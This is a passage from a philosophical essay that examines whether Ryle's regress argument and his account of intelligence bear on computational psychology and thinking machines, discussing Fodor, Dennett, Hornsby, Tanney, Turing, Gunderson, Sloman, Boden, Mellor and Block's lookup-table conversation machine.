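The American philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to defend psychologists who explain skills by rules that people follow unknowingly. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) begins with a deliberately silly theory of how people tie their shoes, in which a little man in the head keeps a library. When someone means to tie his shoes, the little man takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the first instruction, to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labelled with the same words, and wheels, cogs and levers make the hand grasp the lace. He continues this way until he reaches the word "end", then puts the book back.

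Philosophers call a little man of this sort a homunculus. The obvious objection is that he explains nothing, because he has to read and understand instructions, and that ability is as hard to explain as tying shoes. Fodor answered that the explanation lies in the instructions, and that the little man only stands in for faculties that psychologists could not yet describe. If grasping a shoelace is too complicated to control with one button, the little man can telephone a foreman, who supervises workers with simpler jobs such as bending the fingers of the left hand.

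Fodor accepted one version of Ryle's regress. His imagined library of instructions has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but, he insisted, none on speaking Latin well. If speaking Latin well required separate instructions, then doing that well would require still more, and so on. A fluent speaker does the same thing as a halting one, only better. Ryle would have agreed, since he had argued that driving carefully is not driving plus a second activity.

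In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor compared the mind to a computer to explain how the chain of instructions ends. Programmers usually write in a programming language, which the computer has to translate into its machine language before it can run the program. Formulas in the machine language correspond directly to the computer's physical states and operations. Engineers have built the computer so that it does what these formulas require without further instructions.

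A short program for sorting a list of numbers has only four instructions:

1. Start at the left-hand end of the list.
2. Compare this number with the one to its right, and swap them if this one is larger.
3. Move one place to the right and repeat instruction 2, until there is no number to the right.
4. If that pass through the list included any swaps, go back to instruction 1. Otherwise stop.

If the list is 5, 2, 4, the computer swaps 5 with 2 and then 5 with 4, which gives 2, 4, 5. It makes no swaps on the second pass, so it stops. To compare two numbers, it can subtract the first from the second and check whether the answer is negative. A circuit does the subtraction without looking up how to subtract, just as a pair of scales tips without consulting instructions.

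Dennett described this strategy as dividing up labour. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, quotes his advice to analyse each homunculus into "smaller homunculi, but, more important, into less clever homunculi". One homunculus in the sorting program might make passes through the list, giving two numbers at a time to an assistant, who can compare them without knowing that there is a list. Eventually the jobs are so simple that a mechanism can do them, and the homunculi disappear from the explanation.

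The divisions have to produce simpler tasks each time and eventually end, and somebody has to show how physical parts could do the last tasks. Each division must reduce how much the parts have to understand, but not necessarily how much they can calculate, so "less clever" is not quite the right description of them. Hornsby notes that some subsystems of human vision do in microseconds what would take a person without a computer years.

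### Tanney's rejoinder

Tanney thinks that Fodor and Dennett have answered a different argument from Ryle's. Ryle concluded that prior deliberation can't be what makes an act intelligent. Showing that a mechanism could do something like deliberation without a regress gives us no reason to believe that people need such a mechanism.

Tanney examines the model of decision that Fodor offered as overwhelmingly plausible. In this model, a person considers what she could do in her situation, predicts the likely results, ranks them and chooses accordingly. Fodor conceded that someone could go through these steps and still act irrationally, because her beliefs were superstitious or her calculations unsound. He also conceded that the steps are not part of what "rational" means, since angels might be rational by reflex. But he held that something like them may be "empirically necessary" for human beings.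 Tanney replies that if angels can be rational without deliberating, so can human beings. She suspects Fodor of turning a hypothesis about how people work into an account of what rational action is.

Tanney is right that people's occasional deliberation is poor evidence that something like deliberation lies behind all their rational actions. But she is too strict when she says that it would make sense to look for the mechanisms only if rational action required deliberation by definition. Physiologists had good reason to look for nerve circuits in the spinal cord that help to coordinate the legs, even though such circuits are not part of the meaning of "walk". If psychologists found that each extra option made people slower to choose, even when they reported no deliberation, that would be some evidence that they were comparing the options without being aware of it.

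Fodor's more general complaint was that Ryle confused causal questions with conceptual ones. His example was an advertising slogan that called the cereal Wheaties the breakfast of champions. In one sense, the slogan is true because a fair number of champions eat Wheaties. A nutritionist might explain its truth by the cereal's vitamins. The two answers are compatible, so Ryle's account of what makes behaviour intelligent does not rule out a psychologist's account of what causes it.

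Tanney accepts that one question can have both kinds of answer, but denies that there must be a causal answer inside the thing we are asking about. The champions may eat Wheaties because the manufacturer pays them to, in which case the vitamins are irrelevant. An anthropologist from Mars who wanted to know why a penny can buy things would learn little from analysing its metal and would need to study banks and shops. Tanney suggests that psychologists who look inside the skull to find out why people's actions fit their beliefs may be making the same mistake.

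The comparison with a penny's purchasing power is helpful for abilities that depend on institutions, such as being able to sign a treaty, but less convincing for arithmetic. Two pennies of the same design have the same purchasing power even if one is badly scratched. But if two pupils have had the same lessons and only one can do long division, there is presumably some difference between the pupils themselves. A psychologist can reasonably look for that difference in the pupils, although she also needs to understand the practice of arithmetic to recognise which one is getting the answers right.

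### Does the sorting program follow rules?

In another objection, Tanney distinguishes a person who consults a rule and acts on it from a thing whose behaviour merely conforms to one. Someone who consults a recipe can misread it, apply it to the wrong dish or decide to ignore it. But a computer does what its machine language requires unless it breaks down. Tanney concludes that when Fodor turns rules into mechanical causes to stop the regress, they are no longer rules that anyone follows.

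Suppose the programmer forgets the fourth instruction, so the computer makes only one pass. Given 5, 4, 2, it will produce 4, 2, 5 and stop. The computer has carried out every instruction it had. The mistake was the programmer's, because she wanted a sorted list but wrote instructions that do not always produce one. Tanney says that if any rules are being followed here, the designer is following them.

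This supports Tanney's distinction, but Fodor can point to a difference between the program and something that only conforms to a rule. Planets conform to Kepler's laws, but no representation of those laws makes them move. The computer's stored instructions do affect what it does. If an engineer changes "larger" to "smaller" in instruction 2, the computer will sort the list in descending order. She could also wire three comparing circuits together to sort any three numbers without stored instructions, but she would have to rewire them to reverse the order.

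Tanney would reply that Kepler's laws are the wrong comparison, since they are not rules that anyone could obey or break. That is true, but the difference between the stored program and the wired circuits remains. "Following a rule" can mean consulting and interpreting it, as a cook does, or it can mean that a representation of the rule is among the causes of one's behaviour. The computer follows rules only in the second sense, which is all Fodor needs to stop the regress but does not justify him in saying that the computer understands its instructions.

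Tanney extends her point about designers to systems that learn. When engineers train an artificial neural network by adjusting the strengths of its connections, they decide which outputs are right. But a teacher also decides which of a child's sums are right, and nobody infers that only the teacher can do arithmetic. Tanney could answer that the child joins a practice and can eventually correct others in it, including the teacher. That difference concerns what the child can do, though, and doesn't depend on who first set the standard.

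### Which premise does each side reject?

Ryle and Tanney reject premise 1. They accept that people can consult rules well or badly, and that consulting them badly does not make a performance intelligent. Fodor also rejects premise 1 as an account of what makes an act intelligent, because he allows that angels might act rationally without any prior operation.

He differs in proposing that human beings' intelligent acts depend on computations. That would start a new regress only if the computations had to be intelligent too. So Fodor and Dennett have to deny the counterpart of premise 3 for computations. They think operations nobody would call intelligent can together make an act intelligent.

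The sorting program shows that operations that do not involve consulting anything can add up to a successful performance, but not that they can add up to an intelligent one. By Ryle's standards the program is more like a drilled recruit, since it never improves with practice and does not adapt to a new kind of task. The regress argument cannot settle whether a much larger collection of such operations could do what Ryle's mountaineer or advocate does. The argument therefore does not count against computational explanations of thinking, but their avoiding the regress is not evidence that they are true.

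A psychologist can still ask what enables a cook to make a good omelette without a recipe. The answer might be a computation, as long as the psychologist does not treat that computation as another act of intelligent cooking.

### What a person does and what happens inside her

Even if computations do not lead to a regress, it may be a mistake to describe them as thinking. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation. At the personal level, we explain a person's actions by her sensations, needs, desires, intentions and beliefs. At the sub-personal level, we describe her brain and events in her nervous system.

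Suppose a woman burns her finger and snatches her hand away. We can say that she was in pain, that she knew where it hurt, and that this made her move her hand. Dennett thought this was all we could say in the vocabulary we use for people. A physiologist can go on to describe signals in the woman's nerves, but would no longer be talking about her pain. Dennett acknowledged that the distinction between these two kinds of explanation was already implicit in Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both thought that explanations of what people do come to an end sooner than many philosophers expect.

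The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby defends this early version of the distinction. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, your thought explains what you did, and we know you would have taken another bus if you had thought differently. Hornsby counts this as a complete and genuine explanation. Facts about your brain instead explain how you are able to read the number on the bus, climb aboard and do the other things we take for granted.

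Hornsby argues that philosophers who put agency inside the brain face a dilemma. Suppose they say that a woman's trying to move her hand is an event in part of her brain. If that part moves the hand directly, it acts at a distance, like a psychic bending a spoon. If it moves the hand by first moving something else, it would have to know that moving that thing will move the hand, as a bell-ringer knows that pulling the rope rings the bell, but parts of brains don't have such knowledge.

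This is a good argument against treating part of a brain as a little agent, but not against saying that events in the brain cause hands to move. A falling branch can ring the bell by catching the rope, without knowing anything. Hornsby expects her opponents to reply that they never meant to credit parts of the brain with a person's abilities. She answers that they have then left out the person who wanted to move her hand, who is the only thing that could make the movement intelligible as an action.

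### Can part of a machine reason?

Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein make a related objection to much of cognitive science. They say that a brain, or a system in the brain, can't reason or decide, because only a whole human being or animal does such things, just as it is a woman who has lunch, not her stomach. Some of them use the term "mereological fallacy", from the Greek word for a part, for the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole.

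Some descriptions apply to both parts and wholes. If a man's nose is sunburnt, so is he. Anyone making the charge therefore needs a reason to think that "reasons" is like "has lunch" rather than "is sunburnt". Ryle's criteria provide one, because a module that only compares pairs of numbers can't restate an argument or use it on new material, even if it contributes to a machine that can.

This reason does not apply to every part of a larger thing. A navigator is part of a ship's crew, and she can reason. If an engineer built a module that could do everything Ryle asked of a reasoner, installing it inside a bigger machine would not show that it could not reason. Most modules in actual machines do far less, so the charge is fair against people who say these modules literally reason.

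Ryle's regress argument doesn't count against a reasoning machine, because by his criteria the planner would be the whole robot. If the robot doesn't plan, the reason must be something the whole robot lacks.

The causal thesis describes processes inside the robot as planning or reasoning, but this need not make it vulnerable to the regress argument, because a process of planning need not be a planner. When a couple waltz, their movements are the waltz, but it is the couple who dance. Similarly, a defender of the thesis can say that the route search is the robot's planning and that the robot is what plans. She should then avoid saying that the search knows where the pharmacy is, except as a convenient way of describing what the search contributes.

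Hornsby thinks that psychologists can usefully talk this way, treating a subsystem as if it had beliefs, provided they don't take this literally. She objects to Dennett's later work because he applies the same treatment to people, computers and thermostats, which makes a person's beliefs seem no more real than a thermostat's.

Hornsby's distinction might also exclude a whole machine, because it is not simply a distinction between wholes and parts. We explain the behaviour of a mass of gas impersonally, just as we do the behaviour of its molecules. A machine might be like the gas, with nothing at any level that we could explain by what it wants or believes. Hornsby says that her word processor behaves as if it believed she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but that it doesn't really believe anything. That is plausible for a word processor, which shows almost none of the other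 abilities that go with having a belief, but we would need a further argument to show the same of every machine.

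## How has Ryle's account been used in debates about thinking machines?

Ryle said little about machines in *The Concept of Mind*, and had in mind things like clocks. He wrote that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls either one intelligent. People save that word for whoever is responsible for the performance, such as the clockmaker or the trainer. Ryle's reason was that an intelligent performer applies standards to its own actions, correcting lapses and building on successes, whereas a clock only meets standards set by someone else.

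Ryle's best-known remark about machines comes from his chapter on the will: "Men are not machines, not even ghost-ridden machines." He added that they are men, and that this is a tautology worth remembering. He was answering people who feared that physics would one day explain everything and leave no room for intelligence. In his view, the discoveries of physical science no more rule out purpose or intelligence than the rules of grammar rule out style or logic in prose.

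The remark is a tautology about men, so it cannot settle whether computers can think. No man is a dog either, but that does not mean dogs cannot see. The comparison with grammar may slightly help the case for thinking machines. If a person can be intelligent although her body obeys the laws of physics, then the fact that a computer's circuits obey the same laws does not show that the computer is unintelligent.

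An opponent could object that grammar leaves a writer free to choose what to say, whereas a program dictates the computer's every step. The philosopher Sloman (1978) answered a similar worry in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. A computer stores its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can alter them as it runs, partly in response to input from a camera, a microphone or a person typing. Eventually, none of the original program may remain. Such a computer is unlike a clock, but this doesn't make it intelligent by Ryle's standard, since the alterations might be for the worse. The hospital delivery robot meets part of the standard because it changes its route when it detects a closed corridor, but it never gets better at finding routes.

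### Turing's imitation game

In October 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in *Mind*, the philosophy journal that Ryle edited. Turing did not mention Ryle. He replaced the question whether machines can think with a question about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and for most of the paper he treated the machine's task as passing for a human being. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

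Turing was closest to Ryle in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a man thinks is to be that machine or man. Ryle had used much the same argument against the official doctrine. Turing didn't deny that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he thought we could answer his own question without solving the mystery.

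He also pointed out that examiners already use something like his game when they question a pupil aloud to find out whether she understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Ryle's parrot, which squawked "Socrates is mortal" at the right moment, could not have answered follow-up questions like these.

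But the imitation game tests only what a player types. Ryle's marksman and mountaineer show their skill mainly by what they do. His skater says that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge, so an interrogator who had only the skater's typed messages would wrongly conclude that he trusted the ice.

Turing's game also rewards imitation for its own sake. Turing expected that a machine might give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, so it would have to make deliberate mistakes. In one of his specimen answers, a player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives a total that is a hundred too low. Ryle, by contrast, cared about mistakes because a learner corrects them. A machine that reasoned well, but not at all like a person, could lose Turing's game and pass Ryle's tests. Turing accepted that a machine might think and still lose, and claimed only that we need not worry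 about this if some machine manages to win.

The two men also disagreed about method. Turing thought that looking for the meaning of "think" in common usage would amount to settling the matter by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. Ryle's whole book depends on how people use such words, but he examined what leads competent speakers to apply a word or take it back, rather than counting opinions. His account also gives a better reason than Turing's for taking the game seriously. Fooling somebody is not in itself a sign of thought, but an interrogator who can ask about anything can test a great many abilities, including the ability to reuse an argument in different words. Five minutes is too short to test many of them.

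Turing also proposed that engineers could build a "child machine" and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Ryle might have liked this proposal better than the imitation game, because the machine would have learned what it knows, as he required of anyone who recognises a tune or obeys an order. The game does not require this, since the interrogator never asks how the player came by its answers.

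### A box of rocks

The American philosopher Keith Gunderson replied to Turing with a parody, published in *Mind* in 1964. An interrogator puts his foot through a hole in a wall, somebody on the other side steps on his toe, and he has to say whether it was a man or a woman. Gunderson then replaces one of the players with a box of rocks fitted with an electric eye, which drops a rock on any foot that breaks the beam. Even if the interrogator can't tell the difference, nobody would conclude that the box has the abilities of a person who steps on toes. Gunderson also compared Turing to a salesman who promises an all-purpose vacuum cleaner and then only shows it picking up dust.

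Gunderson (1970) returned to machines in *Philosophy and computer simulation*, written for a collection of essays on Ryle. He thought machines might help philosophers characterise the mental, a problem on which they were stuck. He compared the problem to the tar-baby, the sticky figure in the American folk tale that traps Br'er Rabbit by his fists, and hoped that "Br'er Robot" would be a more formidable opponent.

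The parody contains two objections, and Ryle's account supports one much more than the other. He would have agreed that a single performance doesn't establish an ability, since his drunken chess player makes one excellent move without having the skill. But this is a weak objection to Turing, because his interrogator can change the subject. The box in the parody only drops rocks, and no similar trick would enable a machine to discuss a sonnet it had written.

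The other objection is that it matters how the performer gets the result. Ryle accepted this only to the extent that the difference would show in what else the performer would do, whereas the causal thesis holds that the inner process matters in its own right. Both views can say that the robot discussed earlier stopped planning when its engineer replaced its route search with a stored list of routes. A Rylean's reason would be that the robot would fail if somebody closed a corridor, and a causal theorist's would be that nothing in it compares possibilities. The two would usually reach the same verdict about an actual machine, provided that the Rylean had tested it widely enough.

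### Minds as architectures

Sloman claimed only a modest debt to Ryle. He wrote that Immanuel Kant had an enormous influence on his 1978 book, and listed Ryle with Frege, Wittgenstein, Austin, Popper and Chomsky among other writers who had "also played an important role". He borrowed Ryle's term "polymorphous" for concepts that cover many different sorts of case. Carefulness is an example, since driving carefully and breaking bad news carefully involve quite different activities.

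Sloman wanted to know what sort of mechanism could do the various things that people do. He sketched an architecture, meaning a set of components and the ways they affect one another. It includes a store of beliefs, a store of motives, a catalogue of resources, an index that records the purpose of each current activity, and "monitors" that compare new information with current purposes. Suppose someone has broken off a job because she has no screwdriver, and she also wants to lay the table. When she finds a table knife, a monitor detects that its blade would fit the screw, and the index lets her return to the job. No component could do this alone, and Sloman thought that no mental ability was basic to the others.

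Sloman held that while a person is doing one thing, her mind contains the potential for many other processes that could have occurred instead. He invited readers to compare this idea with Ryle's account of dispositions. Ryle was content to say what the person would do in other circumstances, but Sloman wanted to explain how a single system could be capable of all these processes. He thought the best way to find gaps in such an explanation was to try to program the system.

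On belief, Sloman came closer to Ryle's critics. He said that believing there is a tiger in the next room does not involve any disposition to behave. The belief produces a disposition to lock the door, run away or call for help only when it combines with another state, such as fear of tigers. Ryle could have answered that the believer is still disposed to draw conclusions about the tiger and to be surprised if the room turns out to be empty. Sloman's architecture can also accommodate these dispositions, as effects of the belief on other parts of the system.

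Sloman and Ryle disagreed more clearly about perception. Sloman's group at Sussex University wrote a program called POPEYE to read words in pictures made of dots, where letters could overlap and there could be stray dots. Almost any fragment of such a picture is ambiguous out of context, so the program worked at several levels at once, grouping dots into lines, lines into bars, and bars into letters and words. For example, a vertical bar with a horizontal bar extending left from its middle is probably part of an H, so there is likely to be another vertical bar at the far end. Sloman thought that human seeing also involves grouping and interpreting fragments, mostly unconsciously, and noted that this seemed to contradict what Ryle had said.

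Ryle and Sloman agreed that a perceiver uses what she has learned. They disagreed about whether using it consists of further processes, which Sloman was willing to call inferences. He complained that if perceiving cannot be broken down into smaller processes, nobody could use a theory of perception to design something that perceives. This is a good reason for a designer to look for such processes, but it isn't a fair criticism of Ryle, who was explaining what we mean when we say that someone recognised a word. The POPEYE program shows that unconscious inference is one way to get from dots to letters, but only experiments on people could show whether people do it that way.

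In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), Sloman applied the same approach to a thermostat. The thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms or cools, and a dial that somebody sets. Sloman called the bend of the strip belief-like and the setting of the dial desire-like because of how they work together to switch the heating on and off. He did not conclude that a thermostat has beliefs like ours, which belong to an architecture with many more parts.

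Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argued that different architectures call for different mental concepts. He distinguished three layers:

- Reactive mechanisms respond automatically when something triggers them.
- Deliberative mechanisms consider what would happen if the creature did this or that, and form plans.
- A layer that he called "meta-management" monitors and evaluates what the other layers are doing, and partly controls it.

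An insect may have only the reactive layer, so a flea's awareness is very different from a chimpanzee's. Sloman thought that words like "consciousness" refer to loose clusters of abilities, so some questions about which creatures are conscious are ill-defined. In 1978 he had gone further and said that whether we should treat robots like people is ultimately an ethical question. Ryle would have accepted that such words refer to clusters, since he denied that all thinking has a common ingredient. But he also thought that speakers have public criteria for using these words, and if he was right, whether a particular machine can reason is partly a question of fact.

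### Do virtual machines cause anything?

A computer playing chess contains what software engineers call a virtual machine. Its parts include positions, threats and moves, and it runs on a physical machine made of transistors. Sloman claimed that events in a virtual machine have real effects on one another and on the hardware. He thought we accept similar claims elsewhere. Poverty is not a physical state, but anyone who denies that it can cause theft will find it hard to solve social problems.

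The objection about the mousetrap applies here too, since the transistors seem to leave the virtual machine nothing to cause. In Sloman's view, this objection treats causation as a fluid, so that if the transistors have it all, the chess program has none. He preferred to analyse causal powers in terms of what would happen if things were different. If the program had not found a threat to its king, it would have moved a different piece, and this is true however completely we describe the transistors. We also cannot restate the claim about the threat in the language of physics, because "checkmate" is not a physical concept, and the rules of chess could change while the laws of physics stayed the same.

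This answer makes it harder to separate Ryle from causal theorists. Ryle also describes dispositions by stating what would happen if things were different. If such statements are enough for causal power, then vanity and knowledge of French have causal powers too, as Place argued. A philosopher who thinks a cause must *produce* its effect, as a stone produces a crack, will say Sloman has shown only that the computer's moves depend on events in the virtual machine.

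Sloman did not think behaviour was enough to identify those events. A chess program may examine thousands of sequences of moves and display only one move, and most of its internal processes have no direct connection with the screen. He concluded that we cannot define mental states by dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs, a criticism he directed at some functionalists as well as behaviourists. This criticism does not undermine Ryle's main argument against unobservable episodes, because an engineer can inspect the program's calculations.

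Sloman is therefore much closer to the causal thesis than Ryle was, though he qualified it. He wrote that the components of his architecture have functions defined by their relations with other parts of the system. But what a thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's relations to distant objects. If the Eiffel Tower fell tonight, a sleeping woman's belief that it is standing would become false without any change in her or in what her belief could immediately cause.

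### Is computation inference?

In the mid-1980s, Boden and Mellor debated how much of the mind computational psychology could explain, in *What is Computational Psychology?*. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who wrote widely on artificial intelligence, defined computation in the broadest sense as drawing inferences from representations. She took computational psychology to study how such processes construct, organise and transform the representations in people's minds. This could include a great deal, since remembering, planning and wondering all seem to involve representations. Her model was the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, which describes seeing as a series of computations that begins with the pattern of light on the retina and ends with a belief about what is where. But she doubted whether computation could explain how people's attitudes change.

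The Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor accepted Boden's definition of computation but argued that it left out most of psychology. He began by arguing that when he sees a rainbow and infers that it is raining, the belief is his, not his brain's. When a car accelerates, its carburettor opens and its wheels turn faster, but neither event is the car's acceleration. Similarly, changes in his eyes and brain make him come to believe that it is raining, but none of them is his coming to believe it.

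Mellor drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson and did not cite Ryle, but a Rylean might welcome his position. It also removes a difficulty about causes, because Mellor held that causes and effects are basically facts, not things or events. The fact that a man had a weak heart can be a cause of his death, and the fact that a woman believes it is raining can be a cause of her taking an umbrella. Beliefs can then affect actions, and one another, without being separate items inside the believer. A defender of the causal thesis who adopted this view could still attribute the powers to the whole person, as Ryle did.

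Marr's theory mentions representations at stages of seeing that come before any belief, so Mellor had to explain what those representations could be. He argued that a retina has no beliefs, because beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires, and a retina has no desires. Nor does the retina's state represent the light just because it varies with it, since the volume of a gas bubble varies with its temperature without representing it. But the liquid in a thermometer does represent the temperature, because people made thermometers to give them beliefs about it. The early stages of seeing also evolved to give us beliefs, so Mellor allowed that they are representations and that Marr might be right.

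Mellor thought computation could explain hardly any mental processes beyond those involving belief, because inference is good or bad according to how well it preserves truth, and belief is the only attitude that aims solely at truth. Someone who believes that two things are both true can infer either of them, but fear does not allow the same inference. A bride may fear that her uncle will come to the wedding and make a speech without fearing that he will come. Mellor also thought computation could not explain action, because people can represent the same thing and act differently if their attitudes to it differ. Anna's belief about the last train leads her to go to the station if she wants to be at home, but to stay where she is if she dreads being at home.

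We could predict what Anna will do by calculating from her beliefs and desires, but Mellor warned against concluding that she acts as a result of any such calculation. Similarly, we can calculate a bubble's surface area from its volume without the bubble performing that calculation.

His conclusion follows only if all computation is inference in this sense, and much of what computers do is not inference. A list of numbers is not true or false, and a sorting program succeeds by putting it in order, not by preserving truth. The delivery robot's route search succeeds if it finds a route to the room someone has typed in. Boden could therefore avoid his conclusion by giving up her definition of computation.

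Mellor could reply that a room number is the robot's goal, rather than another fact about the hospital, only because of how the robot uses it. This is a matter of its functional role, and Mellor had said that computational psychology needs functionalism to tell one attitude from another. That seems correct, and it fits Sloman's separation of motives from beliefs. A machine that only worked out which routes lead to which rooms would be drawing inferences about the hospital, but to plan a delivery it would also need something that plays the role of wanting to reach a particular room.

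### Bank balances and believers

Dennett, who wrote his dissertation under Ryle, begins *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* with a man whose bank tells him that he is overdrawn. The man decides that the bank must keep "anti-cash" in a container with his name on it. He supposes that when his overdraft of £200.43 meets his deposit of £300.46, the two annihilate each other and leave £100.03 in ordinary money, and he starts to worry about how the bank insulates the containers.

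Dennett says Ryle's account clears up this confusion. A bank statement describes what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour payments up to a certain sum, charge interest at a certain rate and issue notes from its cash machines. The bank needs some mechanism to keep track of all this, but the statement doesn't describe it. The comparison suits computers because a bank can move every account to new machines over a weekend without changing anybody's balance. Someone who demanded to know which part of a computer *was* its belief about the pharmacy might be making the same mistake as the man with the anti-cash.

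Dennett did not want readers to take the comparison with a bank balance too literally. A bank is legally obliged to spell out its dispositions towards a customer, whereas Ryle knew better than to define vanity by listing inputs and outputs. Another difference, which matters more for machines, is that a balance exists because banks, customers and courts all treat it as existing. If beliefs existed in the same way, a computer could acquire them simply because people agreed to treat it as a believer.

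Dennett also criticised Ryle for taking it on faith that discoveries about the brain would help little with Ryle's questions. Dennett wrote that this might have been true if brains were no more complicated than banks. He thought the hardest problems in cognitive science probably concern how explanations of what people do relate to explanations of how their brains make it possible, and Ryle had nothing to say about those problems. But Dennett noticed that new ideas in the field, such as "intelligence without representation", resembled Ryle's neglected ones, though Ryle would not have understood them in the same way.

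Dennett's own theory of belief, which he developed from 1971 onwards, concerns ways of predicting what a system will do. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which would take far too long, or from its design, by assuming that each part works as intended. We can also treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win, work out what it ought to believe about the position, and expect it to choose the best move it can find. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range of cases.

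Dennett's method clearly shows Ryle's influence, since it doesn't rely on private episodes and other people can check its predictions. But Dennett starts by assuming that the system is rational and works out what it should believe, whereas Ryle started from what a particular person tends to do, however foolish. Sloman also objected to the assumption of rationality, in a later note to his book. He contrasted Dennett's method with his own "designer stance", in which one asks what the parts of a system do for it, and pointed out that insects and microbes function well without being rational.

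Dennett's condition is also easier for a machine to satisfy than Ryle's. Treating a thermostat as if it believed the room was cold gives correct predictions, but so few that the belief adds almost nothing. Treating a good chess computer this way gives many more, because its opponents do best if they assume it has seen their threats. The computer satisfies Dennett's condition, at least for chess, even if it plays no better after ten thousand games than after one. Ryle would have wanted to know whether it could learn from a defeat. If it could not, he would probably have credited the programmers for its moves, as he credited the clockmaker for the clock's good time.

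## Can a machine meet the behavioural or causal test and still lack a mind?

A chess computer works out its own moves, even if its programmers deserve the credit for its method. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a talking machine that works out nothing. He supposes that a large and clever team has written down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always makes sense. To keep that party's remarks consistent, the writers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

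The machine stores the whole list. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The questioner replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

### How big is the table?

Suppose the questioner and the machine use a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and consider only strings of 100 words, which is less than a minute of ordinary talk. There are 20,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of strings is

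20,000^100 = (2 × 10^4)^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^430.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are nonsense, but leaving them out hardly helps. If on average only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 strings would remain. For an hour-long conversation, Block allows 100 sentences of twenty words each and guesses that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of that length, which gives 10^1500 conversations.

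Nobody will ever build the machine, but Block answered that it only needed to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. If that definition were right, anything with the capacity would be intelligent, including things nobody could build. Block's machine would have the capacity, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

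He defined intelligence as a capacity, rather than a disposition, so that the definition would avoid familiar objections to behaviourism. A paralysed person, or a clever one who always pretends to be stupid, is not disposed to give sensible answers but still has the capacity to. The super-spartans, who hide their pain, suggest the opposite case of someone who pretends to be in pain. It is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, but the stored table shows a way it could.

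### Talk without reasoning

Suppose the questioner types, "The last bus leaves at eight and it is now nine. How do I get home?" The machine prints, "You'll have to walk." If a person said this, her beliefs about the bus and the time would together have led her to it. If she came to believe that the last bus leaves at ten, she would change her answer and whatever else she was going to say about getting home.

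Nothing in the machine corresponds to either belief. An engineer can change the stored reply, but this affects only conversations that have gone exactly this way. To make the machine talk as if it believed that the last bus leaves at ten, she would have to rewrite every conversation in which the time matters, one by one. Ryle said that the skater's shudders, warnings and inferences hang together because they all concern thin ice. The machine's remarks about buses hang together only because the writers made them consistent.

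The machine therefore passes the behavioural test but fails the causal one. It searches its list and prints a sentence. None of its processes affects another in the way that accepting a premise affects what a person concludes.

Block accepted that intelligent creatures could process information differently from human beings. If Martians wrote good articles and made enjoyable films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found different mechanisms in their heads. He claimed only that some kinds of processing are too simple for intelligence. He said that his machine's processing lacked a certain "richness", which perhaps had to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He admitted that he could not say much more.

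### What could Ryle say?

Block regards *The Concept of Mind* as a direct attack on his own position. He quotes Ryle's remark that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, "our inquiry is not into causes" but into capacities, skills and habits. If that is how we judge intelligence, Ryle seems committed to calling the machine intelligent.

Ryle's simplest answer is to credit the writers, as he credited the clockmaker. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the writers thought of it for that very conversation. Block agrees, but adds that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, and nobody would deserve the credit. Ryle could reply that the accidental machine has never learned anything, but the same objection would apply to the man who wakes from an accident able to shoot like an expert.

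Ryle could also ask for a wider test. The machine cannot lay a carpet or keep away from thin ice, and if somebody starts a new conversation after the hour, it will have no record of the first. Block answers by enlarging the table. If a robot's eyes produce pictures made of black and white dots, there are only finitely many possible pictures, and finitely many sequences of them in any given time. The team could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence. The table could also cover a human lifetime, since that is finite too.

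A third answer is that Ryle was describing how we judge one another, not giving a definition, so an exception that could never actually arise does not refute his account. On Tanney's reading, this is what Ryle should say, and it is enough to answer Block's argument as an objection to Ryle himself.

Block's machine holds an hour's conversation by looking up its replies in a table. He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring Jones when we learn how he does it. Ryle could easily explain this, because Jones would be helpless against a single opponent. He cannot explain in the same way the verdict that Block's machine is unintelligent, since the machine has no such weakness within its hour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, contends that the machine's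 linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, makes it unintelligent. That would suit Ryle, but a defender of this view has to find a fault in the behaviour that can be identified without knowing about the table. The causal thesis gives a more direct explanation, that the machine says what a reasoner would say but does no reasoning.

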